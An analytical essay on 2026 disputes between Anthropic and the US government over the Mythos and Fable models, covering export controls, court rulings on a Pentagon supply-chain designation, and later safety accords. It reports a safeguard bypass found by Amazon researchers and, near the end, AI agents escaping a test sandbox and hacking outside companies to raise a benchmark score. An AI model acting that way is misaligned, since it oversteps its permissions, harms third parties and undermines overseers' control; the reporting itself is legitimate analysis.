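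Sceptics, including the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, saw the restricted release as marketing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a related charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would favour it. A company can advertise a product by announcing that it is too dangerous to sell, even if the claim is true. Outright exaggeration is less likely, since the partners could test Mythos themselves. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues in software, 6,202 of them high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

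How Anthropic used the time is better evidence of its motives, though this evidence comes from the company itself. It says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched a public version. As in Spence's example, waiting would have been a bigger sacrifice for a company that had no use for the time.

The warnings about Mythos later hurt Anthropic, because officials took them seriously. Foreign governments and companies were asking for access, and the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that these included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a person close to Anthropic. SK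 Telecom, which some reports named as the company, denied any link with China. By the time Anthropic was ready to sell a public version, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was pressing for export controls.

### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set out how developers could show the government their most capable models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the NSA would use classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got access, and could help choose those partners. Officials had 60 days to design the framework.

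The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House invited AI executives to the signing of that draft, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Developers who took part would give up some time and secrecy in return for confidentiality, an official judgement of their model and a say in who used it first.

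The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Sacks secured this clause because he thought licensing would let the largest developers shape the rules to suit themselves. But the clause limited only that section, so the Commerce Department could still require licences under older laws, and it did so ten days later.

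### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the public and passed sensitive requests to an older, weaker model. The safety of the release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of them and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

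The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. Sacks claimed that Amodei refused to fix it, but a person close to the company denied this.

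Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the order would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

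### The government's case and Anthropic's

Anthropic had spent two months telling the public that Mythos was too dangerous to release. When a large and technically capable company warned that someone had got past the safeguards on a public version, officials had reason to act before they knew how serious the problem was. They could reverse a pause of a few weeks, but might not be able to undo a successful attack on the financial system. If officials judged that such an attack would do 200 times as much harm as a pause, a pause would be justified once the chance of an attack exceeded 0.5 per cent. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Lutnick's letter, as described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

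Anthropic disputed the evidence for the order more than the principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company accepted that principle but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every developer had to recall models over one narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop. It later reported that weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with its contents.

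These arguments are strong on the particular flaw but weaker on whether Anthropic should have paused while officials investigated it, because the company was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake. Uren (2026) criticises both sides in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*. He thinks the government needed a proper process instead of phone calls from Amazon's chief executive, and that Anthropic should simply have agreed to recheck its safeguards.

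Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That complaint is hard to sustain because the framework was not due until August. Anthropic says that the government tested Fable before its release and explicitly approved it. The officials who ran those tests may not have been the ones who panicked on 12 June.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never receive the model, and that the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model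 on another model's answers, which Anthropic has often complained about. Another company sued over the order on 23 June. Even a strong case had limited value for Anthropic in the talks, because a court might have taken months to rule and Anthropic's best models were offline.

### What each side conceded

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by the Sunday after the order. A US official told Axios that they wanted to prove the company had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rejected the first changes, so the engineers made more.

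On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, presumably because the government could vet each organisation that used it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

| | What it conceded | What it kept |
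|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new classifier, an automatic filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Promises to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing Mythos, Fable and later models | The right to sell Fable 5 worldwide |
| The government | The licence requirement, and any demand for safeguards that nobody could get round | The power to impose the controls again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises |

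The promises in the table come from the letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) goes further and offers the government early access to safeguards as well as models, a share of the company's computing power for testing and research, and threat reports before publication. Some of this continues work the company and the government had been doing for nearly two years, so not all of it was a concession.

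Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, these promises carry a penalty. If Anthropic stops reporting malicious use, Lutnick can take its models off the market again. But the letter of 26 June, which first mentioned work on "protocols and standards", did not say what they would contain. Because the duty is vague and the penalty is severe, the government has a lot of freedom to decide later what Anthropic has agreed to. This exposes the company to a kind of hold-up each time it finishes an expensive new model.

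Anthropic also reports that the government's testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought this of the old safeguards, the order was hard to justify on technical grounds. But this account comes from Anthropic itself, and the government had rejected the company's first fixes.

### Pressure to settle

Anthropic's most obvious problem was that its customers had lost access to its two best models three days after the launch. The company was also preparing to go public and had recently been valued at $965 billion. Many of its staff were foreign nationals who needed the models for their work. Its older models stayed on sale, which limited the damage.

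The government was under pressure from several directions:

- *Allied governments.* The order cut off foreign organisations that were using Mythos to repair their software. Trump met allied leaders at the G7 summit in France that week, where they called for cooperation on safety standards.
- *Its own export policy.* The administration was running a programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised it on AI, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that suddenly removing the best models from all foreign use made that programme irrelevant.
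- *Chinese open models.* Investors warned that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Anthropic's tests found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws as Fable had in Amazon's report. The order could not keep that ability from anyone abroad.
- *Federal users.* IBTimes UK reports that government departments were among the first users Lutnick cleared for Mythos 5. The executive order had told officials to help agencies get such models for defence, so the shutdown worked against the government's own plan.

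### The standoff as a war of attrition

The war of attrition is a model in game theory of contests that each side tries to win by outlasting the other. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised it in the 1970s to explain why animals display at each other until one leaves. Each side loses something every day the contest continues, and whoever concedes first gives the other the prize.

A party should wait another day if the chance that its rival concedes that day, multiplied by the gain from winning, is at least as large as the cost of waiting. In the simplest equilibrium these are exactly equal for both sides, so neither can do better by stopping or going on. This gives:

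a party's daily rate of conceding = rival's daily cost of delay / rival's gain from winning

If the government loses 1 unit from each day of delay and would gain 20 from winning, Anthropic concedes at a rate of 5 per cent a day. If Anthropic's losses and gains are the same, the government concedes at the same rate. Such a contest would last ten days on average, and about one in six would last longer than 18. The length of the standoff is therefore compatible with the model, but many other lengths would be too, so this is weak support.

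The model also has the strange implication that the side losing more each day is more likely to win. If Anthropic lost 4 instead of 1 from each day's delay, the formula would leave its rate of conceding at 5 per cent but raise the government's to 20 per cent, because the government would have to concede more often to make waiting worthwhile for Anthropic. Anthropic would then win four times out of five. But in June Anthropic made most of the changes while its best products were offline.

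Other features of the dispute also fit badly. Neither side won everything, and the government released the models in stages. Delay may have helped the government at first, since an official told Axios on 12 June that the models had to stay locked until national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. A government that benefits from waiting has no reason to concede during that time, so a company that knows this should concede at once. Anthropic also could not end the contest just by conceding, because officials had to decide whether its changes were good enough.

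#### What each side didn't know

In a more realistic version, each side knows how much it loses by waiting but not how much its rival does. Parties that lose a lot each day then tend to concede early, which removes the strange result. Those that hold out gradually convince their rivals that they can wait. Suppose the government thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be able to wait for months or to be in a hurry, and that a company in a hurry would have a 10 per cent chance of conceding each day. After a week without a concession, the government should put the chance that Anthropic can wait at about 68 per cent, rising to 87 per cent after 18 days. The government would then have more reason to compromise.

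Private information seems to have mattered at the start. Officials issued the order partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic says that nobody raised this suspicion in the talks about Fable. If both accounts are right, the company was trying to prove that one flaw was harmless while officials were also worried about Chinese access, a concern they may have withheld to protect an intelligence source.

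Most of the later delay can be explained more simply by the time the government needed to test Anthropic's changes, which the company offered within days. If the two sides had only been waiting for each other to give in, Anthropic could have made its final offer on the first weekend. The rejected fixes suggest that it did not yet have safeguards the testers would accept. Still, the talks reached an impasse on 16 June and had restarted by 18 June, so stubbornness may have added a few days to the delay.

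### A different negotiator

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, became more prominent as the talks went on. IBTimes UK describes him as taking over from Amodei, whom White House officials disliked for his public warnings and his support for Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. Lutnick had sent the order to Amodei but addressed his letters of 26 and 30 June to Brown. However, a source told Axios that nobody had replaced Amodei, and that Brown took part because he could go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists.

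Both accounts could be true. A new negotiator doesn't change what either side gets from a deal, but can make it easier to reach one. Amodei had told officials that the flaw was not serious, so he would have lost face by announcing a fix for it. Brown could present the same fix as engineering work. He may also have been more believable on technical questions because he could answer follow-ups on the spot.

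Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's manner mattered as well as the substance. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios during the dispute that a change of attitude might be enough if perfect safeguards were impossible. As Jervis's theory of misperception would predict, officials who already distrusted Anthropic took a technical objection as contempt. However, the change of tone and the improved safeguards came at the same time, so it isn't possible to tell how much difference Brown made.

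### OpenAI accepts a supervised release

On 26 June, the day Mythos received partial clearance, OpenAI launched three systems, including GPT-5.6, for vetted partners only. It accepted government review before a wider release but warned against making such reviews permanent, having already told the government that they were not sustainable. A week later the wider release was still on hold, and OpenAI was in daily technical talks with officials.

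OpenAI's acceptance is weak evidence of how cautious the company is. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market, and a careless developer would have complied for the same reason as a careful one. Suppose a developer would lose 10 from a supervised release and 200 from an export order. It should accept supervision if it thinks refusing carries more than a 5 per cent chance of an order, by the same reasoning as in Segerson and Miceli's formula.

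The order against Anthropic therefore attached a penalty to the voluntary framework before the framework existed. One person familiar with the events told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, came close to confirming this in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

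This kind of threat is quicker than legislation and can target a single dangerous model, but developers don't know what will trigger it. Officials said in June that only models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, but the threshold was classified or undecided. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone. Kessler said, in response to a separate question about rules, that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

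### Why this dispute ended in a deal

Anthropic and the Trump administration settled their dispute over the export order in less than three weeks, although by June they had good reason to distrust each other. Anthropic's earlier talks with the Pentagon had failed over two limits on military use. Sacks insisted that the earlier dispute played no part in the export order, but Herrera and Nolan report that it had deepened hostility to Anthropic among Trump's technology officials.

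This time, the government wanted the product back. The Pentagon had OpenAI as an alternative to Claude, but officials did not think any other model matched Mythos. Sacks wrote within a day or so of the order that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

The two demands also differed in what Anthropic would have to do. A better classifier made Fable more irritating for programmers but did not conflict with any principle the company had declared. Anthropic had long argued for government testing and already accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Dropping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have meant helping with uses it considered wrong or unsafe. The size of the threatened loss explains Anthropic's different responses less well, because the Pentagon's designation also put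 billions of dollars at risk. But that loss was only a possibility when Anthropic refused in February, while its models were already offline when it agreed to the new terms in June.

It was also easier to check whether Anthropic had done what the government asked. Officials could test the classifier themselves, whereas Anthropic had no way to see how the military used Claude on a classified network. Neither side had to trust the other much, because the government could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises, and Anthropic got its customers back immediately without relying on government promises. The law firm Spencer Fane called the result a ceasefire in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

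The settlement bound only one department. In September Lutnick told Axios that the company had "done what we asked" and that he trusted it (*Lutnick*, 2026), but the Pentagon kept its designation of the company.

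## How two courts read Anthropic's restrictions, August to November 2026

Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department left in place the Pentagon's designation, which the company was already fighting in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding the company, partly because of the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude.

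### Two laws and two courts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets him keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, and Anthropic could challenge that designation in an ordinary federal court. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). A company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

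The two courts ruled differently from the start. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the first designation and the wider bans that President Trump and Hegseth had announced. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of military supply decisions during a war.

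### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. A company that alleges retaliation must show that the Constitution protects its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

The government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been discussing how far any government should use AI for surveillance and weapons. Her evidence of the government's motive came mostly from its own officials. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and announced the company's punishment on social media before his staff had made the formal case for it. In his memo justifying the designation, Emil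 Michael complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public, although Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years.

The memo is the strongest of this evidence because Michael wrote it to explain the decision. But he also cited Anthropic's contract terms, the approval role it had supposedly demanded, and its questions about a military operation. Lin's conclusion therefore depends on her finding that the government had not shown these reasons would have led to the decision without the public criticism.

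The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking. Lin thought the record showed officials quietly seeking a deal while trying to punish the company publicly. She was also not persuaded that they feared sabotage, because the government was soon discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

She found that the designation also broke the law it relied on. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as referring to hidden acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to bar military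 contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. Thayer (2026), who criticized the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he argued that the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

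### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

That uncertainty was central to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

FASCSA defines the risk more broadly than section 3252 does. Its definition covers the chance that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" all describe bad intent, so the Pentagon had to find malice. The majority held that people can manipulate something without malice, and that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarizes the test as the supplier's effect on the product, regardless of its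 reasons.

The majority relied on three kinds of evidence:

- *Influence over the model.* The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply new versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling.
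- *Past refusals.* Claude had turned down tasks that government users had asked it to do, although Anthropic later fixed the problems.
- *Stated restrictions and concerns.* Anthropic had insisted on its two limits, had disputed whether its contract allowed an overseas operation, and had expressed doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy.

Katsas combined these into one argument. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering.

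The refusals are weaker evidence than this suggests, because those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, and the military tests its own version before using it. But testing can miss refusals that occur only in unusual conditions, which are common in combat.

The majority rejected both constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. In rejecting the claim about the lack of warning, it cited the urgency of the situation, since war with Iran began within days, and Anthropic's opportunity to respond afterwards. Anthropic did respond, and the Pentagon did not change its findings.

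Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law too far. In her view, Congress wanted to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging government systems and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer extends the worry to other industries. It asks whether a cloud company that says it will cut off customers who don't pay is now a supply chain risk too, since it can also disrupt a government system.

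### Where the rulings conflict

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions did the court review? | The section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The FASCSA designation |
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
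| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, officials should have warned it first | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to respond were enough |
| Do later dealings with Anthropic undermine the claimed risk? | Yes | No, they were limited |

On the first three questions, both courts could be right. The laws are worded differently, and Lin had to judge sweeping public orders that were not before the D.C. Circuit. A government could in principle issue one order to silence a critic and another because it needs a dependable product.

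The last three answers are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations in the same week, after the same negotiation, so he is unlikely to have had entirely different motives for them. On notice, Lin relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier. That ruling required the Pentagon to hear from Hesai before labelling it a Chinese military company, unless there was a specific need for haste. The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about whether haste was necessary.

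They also disagreed about what made Anthropic different from other suppliers. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, and Lin concluded that only Anthropic's public stance set it apart. The majority thought Anthropic differed because it cared about its restrictions and had shown it could train a model to refuse.

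Neither court has to follow the other. The government's appeal against Lin's first order had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the ruling, contractors still had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work because the government needed only one valid designation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### When a stated limit counts against a developer

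Anthropic had presented its limit on autonomous weapons as a sign of reliability, since it would not sell a model for work the model might do badly, but the majority accepted the same limit as evidence of unreliability. Jervis's theory of misperception suggests that a suspicious ministry might read it that way. After the ruling, a ministry that does so has a court's support, and a developer has to consider that risk when stating a limit.

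To illustrate, suppose a developer gains 12 in trust from customers and staff by stating a limit, and would lose 60 if it were designated. If it sees a 5 per cent chance that the limit will lead to a designation, the expected loss is 3, and even an insincere developer will state the limit. If the ruling raises that chance to 25 per cent, the expected loss is 15, and an insincere developer will stay silent. A sincere developer that values the limit itself at another 10 will still state it. By Spence's reasoning, the ruling could make the limits developers still state more believable to the public. Those limits might also come mainly from developers with little government business to lose.

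A limit that exists only in a contract is easy to doubt. Training the model to refuse makes the limit credible, in the way that Schelling recommended, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading it also brings the developer within FASCSA. Stronger proof that a developer will keep such a promise therefore strengthens the government's case for excluding it.

Governments could lose information too. Suppose five of ten developers train restrictions into their models. If those five disclose this, a ministry can test for the restrictions or buy from the other developers. But if disclosure could lead to a designation, all ten may stay silent, and any model the ministry chooses would then have an even chance of containing an undisclosed restriction. The ministry can reduce the problem by requiring suppliers to declare their restrictions and testing the models itself, though declarations are useful only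 if honest suppliers aren't punished for making them.

### Courts as a way for governments to bind themselves

A government may get more from its partners if courts can restrain it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, uses this idea to explain English public finance. The Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend, repaid them late and dismissed judges who obstructed them, so lenders were wary. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million by 1697, because lenders had more reason to expect repayment.

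The history does not fit the theory neatly. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. Investors may need to see a government obey its courts many times before they count on it to do so.

A developer deciding whether to work for a government has a similar problem. Suppose the work is worth 9 to it but carries a 25 per cent chance of a dispute that ends in a designation and a loss of 60.

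| Protection from the courts | Expected loss | Does the developer take the work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | No |
| A 60% chance that a court promptly cancels the designation | 6 | Yes |
| The same chance, but the ruling comes so late that the developer loses 30 anyway | 10.5 | No |
| The government can use two laws, and the developer has a separate 60% chance under each | 9.6 | No |

Lin's rulings provided some of the protection in the second row. Within a month of the announcements, she stopped the punishments that threatened Anthropic most, including the order that would have cut it off from any company with a military contract. But she acknowledged that the Pentagon could still enforce such an order by quietly choosing contractors that avoid Anthropic.

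The FASCSA case looks more like the last two rows. The court took six and a half months to rule, and the designation stayed in force throughout. By the time of the ruling, the Pentagon had almost finished removing Claude. Because the majority does not require malice, a developer that openly keeps a limit now has less protection than it could have expected in February.

The majority had a constitutional reason for its restraint. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judges can't easily test whether a model will work in combat, and voters can't remove them if they are wrong. But the power that makes the Pentagon's threats more believable also weakens its promises, because a later secretary could object to limits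 that a developer has been told it may keep. Congress could give developers a firmer answer than the courts by stating in FASCSA whether an openly declared restriction counts as manipulation.

### The rehearing petition and the share sale

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Opponents again used the company's own words against it, with a think tank aligned with Trump citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI in a brief supporting the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026) reported on 10 November. On 18 November the government filed its opposition, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

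That argument is hard to reconcile with the breadth of the September ruling, though the government can point out that few suppliers will ever train restrictions into a military product. Full courts rarely grant petitions for rehearing. However, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) notes that the full D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse thinks a rehearing is likely. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

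Anthropic sold shares to the public that month with the designation still in force. It had claimed that the designation damaged its reputation ahead of the sale, while the government had cited its rising revenue as evidence that it suffered no stigma. Lin gave the revenue figures little weight because they came from the months after she had suspended the widest bans. Investors paid $81.3 billion for the shares, so they did not regard the dispute as fatal, but how much they would have paid without it is unknown. If the designation had lowered the share price by only 2 per cent, Anthropic would have lost about $1.7 billion, more than eight times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

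## Incidents, calls to slow down and the White House accord, July to December 2026

Three weeks after Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test and hacked other companies. By the end of September, more than a thousand employees of leading developers had asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, and six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

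### What the incidents did to trust

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the cloud computing company Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

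In these incidents the damage happened during testing, a stage that only the developer could observe. Governments had treated testing as safe. The White House's executive order in June, for example, was based on the assumption that officials could examine a model before it could do damage. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. If the report is right, officials have reason to doubt the company's judgement as well as its technology.

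OpenAI's agents also reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company delayed telling the Australian government. A company can have good reasons to wait, since its first account of an incident may be wrong and an early announcement could show other attackers where to look. But Australia couldn't respond to an intrusion it didn't know about, and once a company has reported an incident late, its silence is less reassuring.

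Suppose 20 out of 100 developers have had an incident. If all 20 report promptly, a government can infer that the other 80 have had none. If only 10 do, the government hears nothing from 90 developers, 10 of which have had an incident, so there is an 11 per cent chance that any given silent developer is hiding one.

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, but those reports go to the two states. A foreign government has to rely on its own laws, Washington or the company to learn about an incident.

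### Why developers asked for restraint

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) names Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research, but they did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

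Amodei went further in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises his proposal as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported him. Anthropic also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers that work inside a company and can see its unreleased models. OpenAI promised to do the same.

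Anthropic had already argued against slowing down alone when it weakened its safety policy in February. The developers could agree on a shared pace, but US competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Plaintiffs have sued the companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A government could set one limit for everyone and protect the companies from such lawsuits.

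The developers' words and acts differ greatly in how much they show about their sincerity:

| Act | Main kind of signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The employees' letter | Cheap talk | The signatories promised nothing about their own companies' work |
| Anthropic's offer in June to finance a campaign for a law on model testing | Cheap talk at first; a sunk-cost signal once it spends the money | It can't recover the money if the campaign fails |
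| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Mostly cheap talk | Amodei would face some embarrassment if Anthropic then raced ahead |
| The pledges on embedded evaluators | Tied hands, if the evaluators can report what they find | The company would suffer when they exposed a broken promise |
| The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Sunk-cost signals | Neither company can recover the lost time |

Amodei described Anthropic's June proposals, which also covered job losses, as first steps "to signal our seriousness". The letter is harder to interpret. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Their employees therefore risked little by signing, and would have shown more conviction if their employers had opposed it.

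OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. Both companies lost time in a close race, but careless developers might also have paused after such an embarrassment. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to stop. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer is careful, and expects 90 per cent of careful developers and 80 per cent of careless ones to pause after a public break-in. A pause should then raise the government's estimate only to 43 per cent.

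### Safety rules as protection for large companies

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. He has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

An audit that costs $5 million takes 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Large companies can also influence rules that small ones barely see. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate the most powerful models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the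 smaller developers' discontent. Another critic, the investor Ben Horowitz, has his own interest in the matter, because his firm helped launch the campaign group that opposes strict AI laws.

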